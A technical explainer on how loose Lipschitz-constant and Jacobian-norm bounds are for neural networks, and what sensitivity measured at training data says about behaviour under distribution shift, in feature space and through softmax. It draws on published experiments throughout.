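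The bound can also be too high when a network adds the outputs of branches. If φ(x) = −x/2, the residual module x + φ(x) halves its input, so its Lipschitz constant is ½. The rule for sums, which Luo and colleagues prove in their survey, gives 1 + ½ = 1.5. For sixteen such modules in a row, the bound is 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, times too high. Luo and colleagues also correct the Lipschitz constant of the sigmoid function from 1, the value given in earlier papers, to ¼. Because the bound multiplies the constants of successive layers, using 1 instead of ¼ in a network with ten sigmoid layers makes the bound about a million times higher.

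*An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures* (Zhou and Schoellig, 2019) compares the product of the layers' norms with the norm of the combined matrix, which is all the weight matrices multiplied together. If every layer has n units and random, normally distributed weights with standard deviation σ, each layer multiplies the product bound by about 2σ√n but the norm of the combined matrix by only about σ√n. The bound therefore becomes looser by a factor of about 2 with each layer.

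Zhou and Schoellig treat the norm of the product of the weight matrices as a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, but for ReLU networks it can exceed that constant. For example, relu(x) − relu(−x) equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Multiplying its weights gives 1·1 + (−1)·(−1) = 2, because the product counts both units as active, though they are never active for the same input.

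ReLUs loosen the product bound further. With a common choice of variance for the initial weights, σ² = 2/n, a layer and its ReLUs preserve the squared length of a vector on average, but the norm of the weight matrix is about 2√2. The product bound therefore exceeds the typical stretch by a factor of about 2.8 per layer, or about 4 × 10²² over 50 layers.

In *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks*, Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023) proved that a single-output network with one hidden layer, d inputs and random weights of this kind very probably has a true Lipschitz constant between two fixed multiples of √d, whatever its width. The product bound grows with the width. For 100 inputs and 10,000 hidden units it is about 156, while √d is 10. The gradient at a typical input also has a norm of about √d, so the network's steepest point is only a constant factor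 steeper than a typical one.

For deeper networks, Geuchen and colleagues' upper bound grows by a factor of at least 2√2 per layer, while their lower bound doesn't grow with depth. Their results therefore leave open how fast the true constant grows.

### The worst direction and a typical one

For a small random step of length r in d dimensions, the root-mean-square output change is r‖J‖_F/√d, while the spectral bound is r‖J‖₂. A standard ImageNet classifier has 150,528 inputs (224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each) and 1,000 outputs. Its Jacobian has at most 1,000 nonzero singular values, each no larger than ‖J‖₂, so ‖J‖_F is at most √1000 · ‖J‖₂. The bound is therefore at least √(150,528/1,000), or about 12, times the root-mean-square change. If nearly all the sensitivity is in a single direction, the ratio is about √150,528, or 388.

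A better program can't remove this factor, because some direction reaches ‖J‖₂. Whether a shift comes close to that direction depends on its cause. Sensor noise is roughly random, but a warmer light changes the colours of every image in a similar way, and a network may be much more or much less sensitive to that change than to noise. If the direction of the shift is known, the derivation can use the rate of change in that direction, ‖J(x + tδ)δ‖, instead of ‖J‖₂‖δ‖. The bound is still sound if the limit on this rate holds along the whole line from x to x + δ.

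### The steepest point and the rest of the path

The mean-value inequality multiplies the whole distance by the steepest slope. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, made two measurements that show how much this loosens the bound.

For the first, they used a network with one hidden layer and MNIST1D, a set of digit-like signals with 40 numbers each. After 50,000 passes through the training data, the largest Jacobian norm at any training input was 19.4. They also divided the change in output by the distance between inputs for every pair of training inputs. The largest ratio was 8.8, less than half of what a K of 19.4 would allow. Along the straight line between two training inputs, the Jacobian norm seldom stays near its maximum for long, and the line seldom points in the direction in which the output changes fastest.

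For the second measurement, Khromov and Singh attacked convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 by searching for input changes of length up to 0.5 that raise the loss. The table gives the largest values over the training images. The width is the number of channels in the first layer.

| Width | Norm at original images | Norm at attacked images | True output change per unit of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
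| 5 | 148 | 140 | 118 |
| 7 | 634 | 658 | 507 |
| 10 | 756 | 739 | 601 |
| 20 | 172 | 173 | 141 |
| 30 | 124 | 129 | 103 |
| 40 | 106 | 102 | 87 |

In each network, the true change was about 80% of the change predicted from the largest norm at an original image. A sound K close to the measured norms would therefore give a fairly tight bound for short moves in harmful directions, but a much looser one for long moves in ordinary directions.

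The table also shows that sensitivity can differ sevenfold between networks that differ only in width. Sensitivity peaks near the width at which the network has about as many parameters as there are training images and so can only just fit them. Wider networks fit the same images more smoothly. The loss on new images follows a similar curve, known as double descent.

### Long distances

A small change to every pixel adds up to a large distance in high-resolution images. Changing every colour value by 0.01, which is barely visible, moves a CIFAR-10 image by 0.55 and an ImageNet image by 0.01 × √150,528 = 3.9. Even if the Jacobian's norm never exceeds 10, the bound allows the logits for the ImageNet image to change by up to 39.

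This bound is too large to be useful. Softmax changes the probabilities by at most half as much as the logits change, so the bound on the change in probabilities is about 19, but two sets of probabilities are never more than √2 apart. With the same norm, a correct logit that leads by 5 is guaranteed to keep its lead only for perturbations of size up to 0.35, because the gap between two logits can change √2 times as fast as the logits as a whole. Spread evenly over the image, a perturbation of that size changes each pixel value by less than a quarter of one brightness level.

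High resolution alone doesn't loosen the bound. Suppose we enlarge each image by copying every pixel into a block of four, and add a first layer to the network that averages each block. Distances between images double, but the averaging halves the Jacobian's norm, so the bound stays the same. The bound gets looser with resolution only when the network is sensitive to fine patterns that the averaging would remove.

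### Upper and lower bounds during training

Khromov and Singh's main experiments compare two bounds on the Lipschitz constant as a network trains. The upper bound is the product bound, and the lower bound is the largest Jacobian norm at a training input.

In one-hidden-layer networks trained on MNIST1D, both bounds rose during training. At a width of 256 units, the lower bound grew 63-fold and the upper bound 66-fold. At 65,536 units, the lower bound grew 40-fold and the upper bound 10-fold. The ratio of the upper bound to the lower therefore hardly changed in the narrower network and fell to a quarter of its initial value in the wider one. Khromov and Singh describe the bounds as starting close together and drifting apart, but only the difference between them grew.

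The ratio grows much more with depth. In trained networks with 64 units per layer and at most five hidden layers, the upper bound grew roughly as the 3.3rd power of the depth and the lower bound as the square.

Khromov and Singh trained ResNet50, a much deeper image classifier with about 50 layers, on ImageNet three times. They measured the lower bound on a subset of 200,000 training images because measuring the norm at every training image would have taken almost as much computation as a whole training run. The upper bound was already about 10²⁷ before training, and the gap between the two bounds reached about 40 orders of magnitude. According to the trends they fitted to the last 30 of the 90 epochs, the upper bound rose about 20-fold over that period, while the lower bound rose by about a fifth.

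An upper bound of 10²⁷ guarantees an output change below 1 only for input changes smaller than 10⁻²⁷. Storing a pixel value as an ordinary 32-bit number can change it by about 10⁻⁸, so the guarantee doesn't even cover rounding errors.

For a vision transformer, Khromov and Singh could measure only the lower bound, because standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant.

### Looking for steeper points

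The gap might be this large because the lower bound misses places between the training images where the network's output changes more steeply. Khromov and Singh looked for such places in ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50. They took the 1,000 ImageNet training images with the largest Jacobian norms, averaged them in pairs, and measured the norms at the averaged images. These were higher than the norms at ordinary training images, but by less than a factor of two. On MNIST1D, they tried about a million mixtures of two inputs, in proportions from 10:90 to 50:50. The largest norm was again much closer to the lower bound than to the upper one.

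The attacks on the CIFAR-10 networks changed the largest norm by between −6% and +4%. This is weaker evidence because the attacks searched for inputs with a high loss rather than a large norm.

Khromov and Singh also built an example small enough to search almost completely. They drew 45 points in the plane from three overlapping groups and trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units until it classified every point correctly. They then measured the Jacobian's norm at a million points in a square around the data.

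| Measurement | Value |
|---|---|
| Largest norm at the 45 training points | 135.8 |
| Largest norm at a million points | 144.2 |
| Product bound | 389.1 |

The lower bound was 6% below the result of the dense search, and the product bound was 2.7 times as large as that result. Searching a square with sides twice as long gave the same maximum. The network was steepest near the boundaries between classes, and some training points were close to them.

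This example favours the lower bound because the groups overlap, which forces the boundaries to pass close to training points. If the groups were far apart, the network could be nearly flat at every training point and steep in the empty space between the groups.

The search is also possible only in very few dimensions. A million points in the plane form a 1,000 by 1,000 grid. An equally fine grid for an ImageNet image would need 1,000^150,528 points, a number with more than 450,000 digits.

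### Why the realistic bound guarantees nothing

Khromov and Singh conclude that the lower bound is the better guide to how the network behaves near real data. Their measurements support this, but the lower bound can't serve as K because it is a maximum over samples, and the Jacobian norm could be larger at other inputs.

The lower bound also depends on the number of images measured. For ResNet18, the largest norm averaged 220 in random sets of 50,000 training images, 249 in sets of 200,000 and 262 in sets of 400,000. The errors Khromov and Singh report for these estimates imply a maximum of about 279 over the full training set of 1.2 million images. Each doubling of the sample added roughly 10 to 14, so more images of the same kind would probably raise the maximum slowly. We can't extrapolate from these figures to images of a different kind, or to points on the line between a training image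 and a shifted one. The blends of ResNet18's most sensitive images tested only the midpoint between the images blended.

The lower bound proves that any sound K must be at least 279 for a region that includes ResNet18's most sensitive training image. The network receives rescaled pixel values, so a change of 0.01 in every original pixel value has a length of about 17 instead of 3.9. Even the smallest sound K for all of ImageNet would therefore allow the logits to change by at least about 4,800.

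A separate K for each image could be much smaller. Khromov and Singh found that in ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, most images have small Jacobian norms and a few have very large ones. A bound for a small region around a typical image doesn't have to allow for the most sensitive images in the dataset.

### How far newer methods close the gap

Recent improvements to global bounds are small compared with these gaps. Syed and Hu tested their formulas on MNIST networks with three layers of 100 to 400 units, and on random networks with up to 100 layers. Their best bounds were 3% to 10% lower than those from ECLipsE-Fast. For a random network with 100 layers of 100 units, the bound fell from 74.6 to 67.6. The best formula varied by network. Syed and Hu compare only upper bounds, so their results don't show how loose the bounds still are.

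Local bounds have improved much more. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) extends the ECLipsE method to a ball around one input by tracking which slopes each unit can have inside the ball. The paper's test used a random network with 30 layers of 128 leaky ReLU units, which have a small slope instead of zero for negative inputs. The product bound was 3.07 × 10¹⁰, about 20 trillion times the Jacobian's norm of 0.0015 at the centre of the ball. As the ball shrank, the certified bound fell by many orders of magnitude. The bound from the most accurate version dropped sharply at a radius of 1/25, and the bound from a faster version did so at 1/125. For the smallest balls, both came close to the norm at the centre.

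The bounds can match the Jacobian norm at the centre of the ball because the method merges a layer with the next one into a single matrix when none of the layer's units can switch inside the ball. This avoids the looseness that comes from multiplying the two layers' norms. If no unit in the network can switch, the ball lies within one linear region and the bound equals the norm at the centre. This is the easiest case, but the method also proves that it applies, which measuring the Jacobian at the centre can't do.

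The networks in these tests were small. The random ones had five inputs and at most 70 layers of about 120 units each. The method covers only fully connected networks, and Xu and Sivaranjani leave convolutional and residual networks to future work.

They also tested the method on an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 128 units, trained with a Jacobian penalty. The product bound was 236. Averaged over 20 images, the certified radius from the local bound was 6.1 times the radius from the product bound. For an image whose top logit leads by 10, the product bound gives a radius of 0.03, so a 6.1-fold improvement would raise it to about 0.18. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the image, changes each pixel by less than two brightness levels.

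The gap is far larger for language models. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 145 million parameters while limiting the norms of the weight matrices throughout. They also changed the architecture to keep the bound low, for example by replacing the residual sum x + φ(x) with a weighted average of x and φ(x), which has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 if φ does.

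A model with strict limits on its weights had a bound of 10 but predicted only 21.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. A model with looser limits and four times as much training data matched the ordinary model's accuracy, but its bound was 10²⁶⁴.

Part of this number comes from compounding overestimates. The slope of attention depends on the size of its inputs, so Newhouse and colleagues first calculate a worst-case limit on the activations in each layer, then use it to bound the slope. If that limit is too high, so is the bound on the slope, and the calculation then multiplies these bounds across layers.

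The largest activation over a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the model operates far from the worst case. They are very likely right, but the size of the activations doesn't determine how fast they change with the input, so this maximum doesn't give an estimate of the true Lipschitz constant.

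## Do Jacobians measured on training data hold far from it?

The Jacobian's norm can be larger at shifted inputs than at the training inputs, as the toy network shows. People often measure it at the training inputs and assume that it is no larger elsewhere. Experiments on ordinary trained networks give results that seem to conflict.

### Along an ellipse through training images

In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) compared a network's sensitivity near its training images with its sensitivity elsewhere. They trained a ReLU network with 20 layers of 200 units on MNIST until it classified every training image correctly, repeated this for a total of 128 runs, and averaged the results.

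They then moved the input around closed curves and measured the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the softmax class probabilities. They also measured how often a hidden unit switched on or off, which shows how often the input entered a new linear region.

Some of the curves were ellipses through three training images. The point halfway along the ellipse between two of the images is two-thirds of each of them minus one-third of the remaining image. If the images show different digits, this point doesn't look like any digit. Other curves were random ellipses centred on zero. Their points typically have the same norm as a training image but are almost never near one.

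Both quantities fell sharply near the training images and stayed level along the random ellipses. They were also lower between images of the same digit than between images of different digits, presumably because a blend of three 4s still looks roughly like a 4.

So the average sensitivity of the probabilities at training images underestimates their average sensitivity elsewhere. The rarer switching also suggests that the first-order approximation holds over larger distances near training images than elsewhere.

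Softmax accounts for some of the drop in the Jacobian norm. Novak and colleagues show that if all logits have gradients of similar size everywhere, the gradient norm of the correct class's probability p is roughly proportional to p(1 − p). This product falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.001 at p = 0.999. If p rose that much near the training images, the norm would drop about 250-fold even if the slope of the logits never changed. Softmax has no effect on how often hidden units switch, so the network itself must also be simpler near the training images. But counting switches doesn't measure how much the slope changes at each one, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop comes from softmax.

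### Why the largest norm hardly changes

Khromov and Singh measured the largest Jacobian norm before and after adding random noise of various strengths to the MNIST1D training signals, using ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 16 to 131,072 units. The norm didn't change significantly. It had also hardly changed under their attacks on CIFAR-10 images.

Novak and colleagues averaged the Jacobian norm of the probabilities, while Khromov and Singh took the largest Jacobian norm of the logits. A classifier with one input variable and two classes shows how both results can hold for the same network. Suppose the gap between its two logits is 5x, so the boundary between the classes is at x = 0. Of 100 training inputs, 99 are at x = 2 or x = −2, and one difficult input is at x = 0.1.

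| Slope | At the training inputs | Everywhere from −2 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gap, maximum | 5 | 5 |
| Probability, maximum | 1.18 | 1.25 |
| Probability, average | 0.012 | 0.25 |

The average slope of the probability is about 20 times higher over the whole interval than at the training inputs, because most training inputs are where softmax is flat. The maximum slope is nearly the same for both, because a single training input near the boundary is enough to find it. A large training set usually has some inputs close to a boundary, which is also where Khromov and Singh found their two-dimensional network to be steepest.

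The noise experiment is more relevant to the bound than the ellipses are, because a sound K must be at least as large as the maximum. The experiment supports the shortcut, but only weakly, because random noise on signals of 40 numbers was the only distribution shift Khromov and Singh tested. A new camera or a different style of handwriting might move many inputs into a steep part of the function that random noise would not reach.

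Error can change a lot even when the largest Jacobian norm stays the same. In the attack experiment, the loss on the altered test images rose significantly while the largest norm barely changed. The attacks only had to move each image in a harmful direction, and they didn't need places where the network was steeper than it already was near its training images.

### Very far from the data

A ReLU network's Jacobian stops changing once the input has moved far enough in a fixed direction. Suppose the input is x + tv, with t increasing from 0. The inputs to the first layer's units are affine in t, so each unit switches at most once. After the last of these switches, the first layer's outputs are affine in t, so each unit in the second layer can switch at most once more. The same argument applies to every later layer. Beyond some finite distance, no unit switches again and the output is a + bt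 for fixed vectors a and b.

The final Jacobian depends on the direction in which the input moves. If the toy network's input starts at (1, 1) and moves right, the Jacobian is (5, 1) from x₁ = 2 onward. If the input moves left, the Jacobian is (0, 1) once x₁ is negative, and if both coordinates decrease together, the Jacobian ends at (0, 0). The norm can't grow without limit because there are finitely many patterns of active units, but it can end up several times larger than at any training input, as it does when the toy network's input moves right.

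Novak and colleagues' networks are a special case because their layers have no bias terms. The logits f of a ReLU network without biases satisfy f(tx) = t·f(x) for every positive t, so their Jacobian is the same at tx as at x. This Jacobian depends only on the input's direction from zero, so larger random ellipses would have given the same logit Jacobians.

The Jacobian of the probabilities can shrink toward zero even while the Jacobian of the logits stays the same. Suppose the gap between the top two logits starts at zero and grows by 0.1 per unit of distance. After 100 units the gap is 10, and softmax makes the top class about 22,000 times as likely as the runner-up, so moving further barely changes the probabilities. Very far from the data, a small probability Jacobian may therefore only mean that the gap between the logits has become large.

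A bound on the Jacobian norm that holds at every distance from the training data doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. Suppose the correct output is x², and a ReLU network matches it exactly at the training inputs −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, connects these points with straight lines, and extends the outermost lines beyond the data. The network's steepest slope is 3 in absolute value, both at the outermost training inputs and everywhere beyond them. Between x = 2 and x = 10, the output rises from 4 to 28, the largest increase the bound allows. But the correct output at x = 10 is 100, so the error is 72.

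### Features that shrink under a shift

Realistic shifts often affect a network differently than moving an input far along a ray does. In *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization*, Qiu, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied graph neural networks, which process objects such as molecules as nodes joined by edges. The networks' features had smaller norms on shifted test graphs than on training graphs.

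To control the size of the shift, they replaced a chosen proportion of each graph's edges with random ones. This kept the number of edges the same, so a loss of edges couldn't explain a fall in the norm. On three datasets, the norms and the accuracy both fell as they replaced a larger proportion of the edges.

Qiu and colleagues adopt an explanation from Kang and colleagues' earlier study, *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. Training tends to produce weight matrices that stretch a few directions strongly and nearly ignore the rest. Training inputs line up with the strongly stretched directions. Shifted inputs line up with them less well, so their features are smaller. Qiu and colleagues confirmed that the weight matrices of a trained graph network have only a few large stretching factors.

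For example, suppose a layer multiplies its input by diag(10, 0.1). The training input (1, 0) gives features of norm 10, and the shifted input (0, 1), of the same length, gives features of norm 0.1. The Jacobian has spectral norm 10 at both inputs. The inputs are √2 apart, so the bound on the change in the features is about 14.1, and the actual change is about 10. Features can therefore shrink even when the Jacobian is large and the features change a lot.

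When the features get small, the constants added in the last layer largely determine the logits, and the prediction drifts toward the same default for every input. The same layer can also produce nearly the opposite effect, growing confidence far along a ray. If the shifted input (0, 1) moves to (0, 100), the norm of the features climbs back to 10, and it exceeds its original value if the input moves further. Pixel values have upper limits, so an image may never get that far.

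A small feature norm seems to be more a symptom of a shift than a cause of the errors. When Qiu and colleagues added a reward for large features to ordinary training, scores on four shifted datasets changed by less than 0.7 percentage points. In their full method, a second network chooses which part of the graph to use, and the same reward steers that choice toward parts that change little between environments. There it raised scores by 1.2 to 5.7 points.

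### Sensitivity and accuracy on ordinary test data

A small Jacobian at the available data could still help someone choose between networks, even without a guarantee, if it predicted better accuracy after a shift. Novak and colleagues studied the case without a shift, where the test images come from the same distribution as the training data. They compared 2,160 networks that classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly and 2,097 that reached at least 99.9% training accuracy on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The networks had up to 65 layers and 65,536 units per layer. Those with a smaller average probability Jacobian at the test images tended to have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy.

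They also compared pairs of networks that differed in a single choice, such as correct or random training labels, or training with or without shifted and flipped copies of the images. The choice that led to better generalisation also led to a smaller Jacobian norm. The number of times hidden units switch tracked generalisation less closely, because larger networks have more units to switch.

All these networks were fully connected image classifiers. Novak and colleagues warn against extending the result to tasks such as weather forecasting, where a small change in the input may correctly produce a large change in the output.

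Every network fitted its training data almost perfectly, which also matters because a network that ignores its input has a Jacobian of zero but is useless. Khromov and Singh came close to this case when they trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with some of the labels shuffled. As the proportion of shuffled labels increased, the largest Jacobian norm rose while the network could still fit the labels, then fell once it no longer could, a sign that the network had learned less.

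The relationship is also less reliable for single images. The test images with the largest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones. This happens because the formula p(1 − p) gives the same value when the probability of the correct class is 0.001 as when it is 0.999, so a confident mistake can look as stable as a confident correct answer.

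### Predicting the loss of accuracy under corruption

In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) tested whether measures calculated on clean CIFAR-10 training data predict how much accuracy a network loses on altered images. They used CIFAR-10-C, which contains corrupted test images, and CIFAR-10-P, which contains sequences of slightly perturbed ones. They trained three types of convolutional network with many combinations of settings and calculated 40 measures for each network.

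The closest measure to a Jacobian norm was the norm of the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient is the transpose of the logits' Jacobian times the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct label, so it is small either when the Jacobian is small or when the network is confident and correct. The benchmark also included the product of the layers' spectral norms, which resembles the product bound. It isn't a sound bound for these networks, because each convolution's norm is computed from its weights flattened into a matrix, not from the full convolution.

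Nakai and colleagues scored each measure by comparing networks that differed in only one setting, such as the learning rate. A score of 1 means the measure always ranks the networks correctly by how much accuracy they lose, −1 means it always reverses the order, and 0 means it does no better than guessing. The table gives averages over the three types of network. Sharpness is how much the loss rises when the weights, rather than the inputs, change slightly.

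| Measure on training data | Training accuracy minus clean test accuracy | Clean accuracy minus CIFAR-10-C accuracy | Clean accuracy minus CIFAR-10-P accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient norm | −0.03 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Sharpness | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Training loss | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Product of layer norms | −0.06 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Of all 40 measures, the input-gradient norm scored highest at predicting the accuracy lost on both altered datasets, although it was useless for predicting the ordinary test gap. It also beat the training loss, so its success probably doesn't come only from how well the networks fit the training data. But the scores are low, since 0.15 corresponds to ranking about 58% of pairs correctly and 0.22 to about 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. The product of layer norms did slightly worse than guessing.

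The result also depends on how the networks differ. The input-gradient norm scored 0.25 on CIFAR-10-C when the networks differed only in weight decay, a setting that keeps the weights small. When they differed only in learning rate, it scored −0.08, which is slightly worse than choosing a learning rate at random.

Nakai and colleagues also used each measure to try to pick, from a set of candidates, the network with the smallest gap between training accuracy and accuracy on the altered images. They scored each choice by its regret, which was 0 for the best network in the set and 1 for the worst. Over 26 sets, choosing by the input-gradient norm gave an average regret of 0.135, compared with 0.394 for random choice. The network chosen by this norm was among the best 20% in 65% of the sets.

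As the paper points out, a small gap doesn't imply high accuracy, because a network could be equally bad on both kinds of image. In this test, however, the gap is nearly equal to the error rate on the altered images, because each candidate can be wrong on at most 1.5% of its training images. Every candidate had an average training loss of at most 0.01, and each wrong answer adds at least 0.69 to the total loss.

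The simpler method of choosing the network with the best accuracy on clean validation images did nearly as well. Its average regret was 0.178, and the two methods' uncertainty ranges overlap widely. The results also cover only small convolutional networks and artificial changes to images. The CIFAR-10-P scores in the table come from images with added random noise, the kind of shift for which sensitivity to small input changes is most likely to matter.

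### Measuring stability on the shifted inputs

A user who has shifted inputs but not their labels can measure the network's sensitivity on those inputs directly. *ODP-Bench*, a benchmark by Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), includes neighbourhood invariance, a method that makes slightly altered copies of each shifted image and checks how often the network gives them the same label. It measures changes in the predicted label instead of derivatives, so it is related to the Jacobian norm but not equivalent to it.

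Yu and colleagues tested how well this score ranks networks by their accuracy on shifted data. A correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking.

| Dataset | Shift | Rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | image corruptions | 0.82 |
| ImageNet-S | sketches instead of photographs | 0.85 |
| ObjectNet | objects from unusual viewpoints | 0.88 |
| FMoW | satellite images from other times and regions | 0.30 |
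| CelebA | blond men, who are rare in training | 0.03 |
| Camelyon17 | tissue images from other hospitals | −0.51 |
| CheXpert | chest X-rays of ill women | −0.79 |

The correlation was above 0.7 on 15 of the 27 image datasets, including several with natural shifts, so the score is useful for more than artificial corruption. On two versions of ImageNet with five levels of corruption, the score became less reliable as the corruption got worse. On Camelyon17 and CheXpert, more stable networks tended to be less accurate.

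Networks trained on CelebA can be stable and wrong. The task is to tell whether the person in a photograph has blond hair, and most blond people in the training set are women. Networks therefore learn to use sex as a clue and confidently classify blond men as not blond. Slightly altering the photograph doesn't change the person's apparent sex, so the wrong answer stays the same.

Yu and colleagues checked whether the method fails simply because such a test group is narrow. They ranked the networks separately on each of the seven categories in PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. These groups are also narrow but have no misleading clue of this kind. The correlations were between 0.76 and 0.85, which suggests that the misleading clue causes the failure on CelebA.

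## What changes when hidden features are perturbed instead of inputs?

We can split a network at any hidden layer into an encoder φ, which turns an input x into features h = φ(x), and a head g, which turns those features into outputs. The mean-value inequality also applies to the head, where K now bounds the norm of the head's Jacobian along the line segment from h to the perturbed features h + Δh.

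After the last hidden layer, the head is usually a single matrix W plus constants, so

Δlogits = WΔh

for a change of any size. This is exact, because the Jacobian is W everywhere and there is no remainder. If wᵢ is row i of W, the lead of logit i over logit j changes by (wᵢ − wⱼ)·Δh. The shortest feature change that closes a lead of m therefore has length exactly m/‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖.

In the toy network, the features are the outputs of the three ReLU units, and W is the row (1, 1, 4). Moving the input from (1, 1) to (3, 1) changes the features from (1, 1, 0) to (3, 1, 1), a difference of (2, 0, 1). Multiplying this difference by W gives 2 + 0 + 4 = 6, the true output change, while the first-order approximation at the input gave 2. The kinks are all in the encoder, so measuring the features at both inputs accounts for them.

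If the network is cut earlier, the head contains several layers, and K has to bound the Jacobian of their composition. The methods are the same as for a whole network, though the product bound has fewer factors. In a transformer, any such bound also requires a limit on the size of the features, because attention has no global Lipschitz constant. Transformers usually normalise the features just before multiplying by W, so the exact formula covers only changes made after normalisation.

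### Measuring a shift in feature space

Write φ(P) and φ(Q) for the distributions of the features of training inputs and shifted inputs. If the labels move with the features along the coupling that gives W₁, the bound on the change in risk becomes

|R_Q − R_P| ≤ L_ℓ · L_g · W₁(φ(P), φ(Q)),

where L_g is the Lipschitz constant of the head, or ‖W‖₂ if the head is one matrix. The encoder's Lipschitz constant is no longer in the formula.

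Distances between features are often more meaningful than distances between pixels. Moving a detailed photograph one pixel sideways can change most of its pixel values, but a good encoder gives it nearly the same features. Encoders can also reduce the number of dimensions, as ResNet50 does from the 150,528 values of an ImageNet image to 2,048 features. Estimates of W₁ from n samples converge at the rate n^(−1/d), which is still far too slow at d = 2,048, so the reduction helps only if the features vary in a few directions.

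Computing φ(Q) requires a sample of shifted inputs, but not their labels. Before the shift happens, the only available bound on the shift in features is the encoder's Lipschitz constant times W₁(P, Q), which reintroduces all the looseness of bounding the encoder.

A more serious problem is that an encoder can map different inputs to the same features. Suppose it does this for inputs a and b, whose correct labels are 0 and 1, and the network outputs 0 for both. If 90% of the training inputs are a and 90% of the shifted inputs are b, the error rate rises from 10% to 90%, even though the two feature distributions are identical and W₁ between them is zero. Each input's correct label stays the same, so this is covariate shift in the inputs, but the probability of label 1 given the features rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Covariate shift in the inputs therefore doesn't imply covariate shift in the features.

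A lower limit on sensitivity prevents this. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A Provable Control of Sensitivity of Neural Networks*, study bi-Lipschitz networks, which satisfy

a‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ b‖x − y‖

for some a > 0 and every pair of inputs. Different inputs then always have different features. If label probabilities change by at most H per unit of input distance, they change by at most H/a per unit of feature distance, so the bound with a label term carries over to the features.

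Kinoshita and Toyoizumi build such a network as the gradient of a convex function, which lets them set both constants directly. In one test, they fitted the line y = 50x while limiting the Lipschitz constant. Their network fitted it perfectly once the limit reached 50, while a network with a limit on each layer needed a limit of about 100. However, their network has to solve an optimisation problem for every input. It also has as many outputs as inputs. A continuous encoder that reduces the number of dimensions cannot map all possible inputs to different features, but can at best do so for the inputs that occur in practice.

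### The Jacobian of softmax

Logits can change without limit, but probabilities can't, so the bound needs one more step if the output of interest is a probability. Softmax turns logits z into probabilities pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ). Raising zᵢ increases the numerator of pᵢ and the denominator of every probability, which gives

∂pᵢ/∂zᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and ∂pᵢ/∂zⱼ = −pᵢpⱼ for j ≠ i.

In matrix form this is diag(p) − ppᵀ. Since z = Wh plus constants, the chain rule gives the Jacobian of the probabilities with respect to the features:

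J(h) = (diag(p) − ppᵀ)W.

The absolute values in row i of the softmax factor add up to pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is at most ½. The spectral norm of a symmetric matrix never exceeds its largest absolute row sum, so the softmax factor has norm at most ½ and ‖J(h)‖₂ ≤ ½‖W‖₂ for every h.

*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that ½ is the smallest possible Lipschitz constant for softmax under a whole family of distance measures, correcting both the value of 1 that many papers had used and a claimed value of ¼. The norm of the softmax Jacobian is exactly ½ when there are two classes, each with probability ½. With more classes it only approaches ½, because reaching it would require the other probabilities to be zero, and softmax outputs are always positive. For ten classes with logits (0, 0, −20, …, −20), Nair measured a ratio of output change to input change of 0.49999995.

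With two classes, ¼ is instead the maximum slope of one class's probability p as a function of its logit minus the other class's logit, because that slope is p(1 − p).

### Saturation

Softmax is saturated when one class has nearly all the probability, so small changes to the logits barely change the probabilities. With two classes and a logit gap of 7, the top class has probability 0.9991, and the slope of that probability with respect to the gap is 0.00091. The table compares the true fall in this probability with the estimate from that slope and with the bound from the largest possible slope, ¼.

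| Fall in the lead | True fall in probability | Linear estimate | Bound from slope ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.003 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.006 | 1.75 |

A shift that removes the whole lead lowers the probability by 0.50, nearly 80 times the estimate. The bound of 1.75 holds but is vacuous, because a probability can't fall by more than 1.

A better method is to bound the logits and then apply softmax. If no other logit gains more than Δ on the top logit, the odds of the top class, p/(1 − p), fall by a factor of at most e^Δ. This holds for any number of classes, because 1/p − 1 is the sum of e^(−lead) over the other classes, where the lead is the top logit minus that class's logit. In the example, the odds start at 1,097 to 1. With Δ = 3, they are still at least 54.6 to 1, so the probability is at least 0.982 and falls by no more than 0.017. With two classes,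 this bound is exact.

### A stability score for the next word

The stability score in *Beyond Confidence* is a tolerance divided by the Frobenius norm of J(h). Liu and colleagues compute that norm without building the matrix. Row i of J(h) is pᵢ(wᵢ − μ), where μ = Σⱼ pⱼwⱼ is the average of the words' output vectors, weighted by probability. Therefore

‖J(h)‖_F² = Σᵢ pᵢ²‖wᵢ − μ‖².

This formula and the linear map from features to logits are exact. The only approximation is applying the norm at h to a change of finite size.

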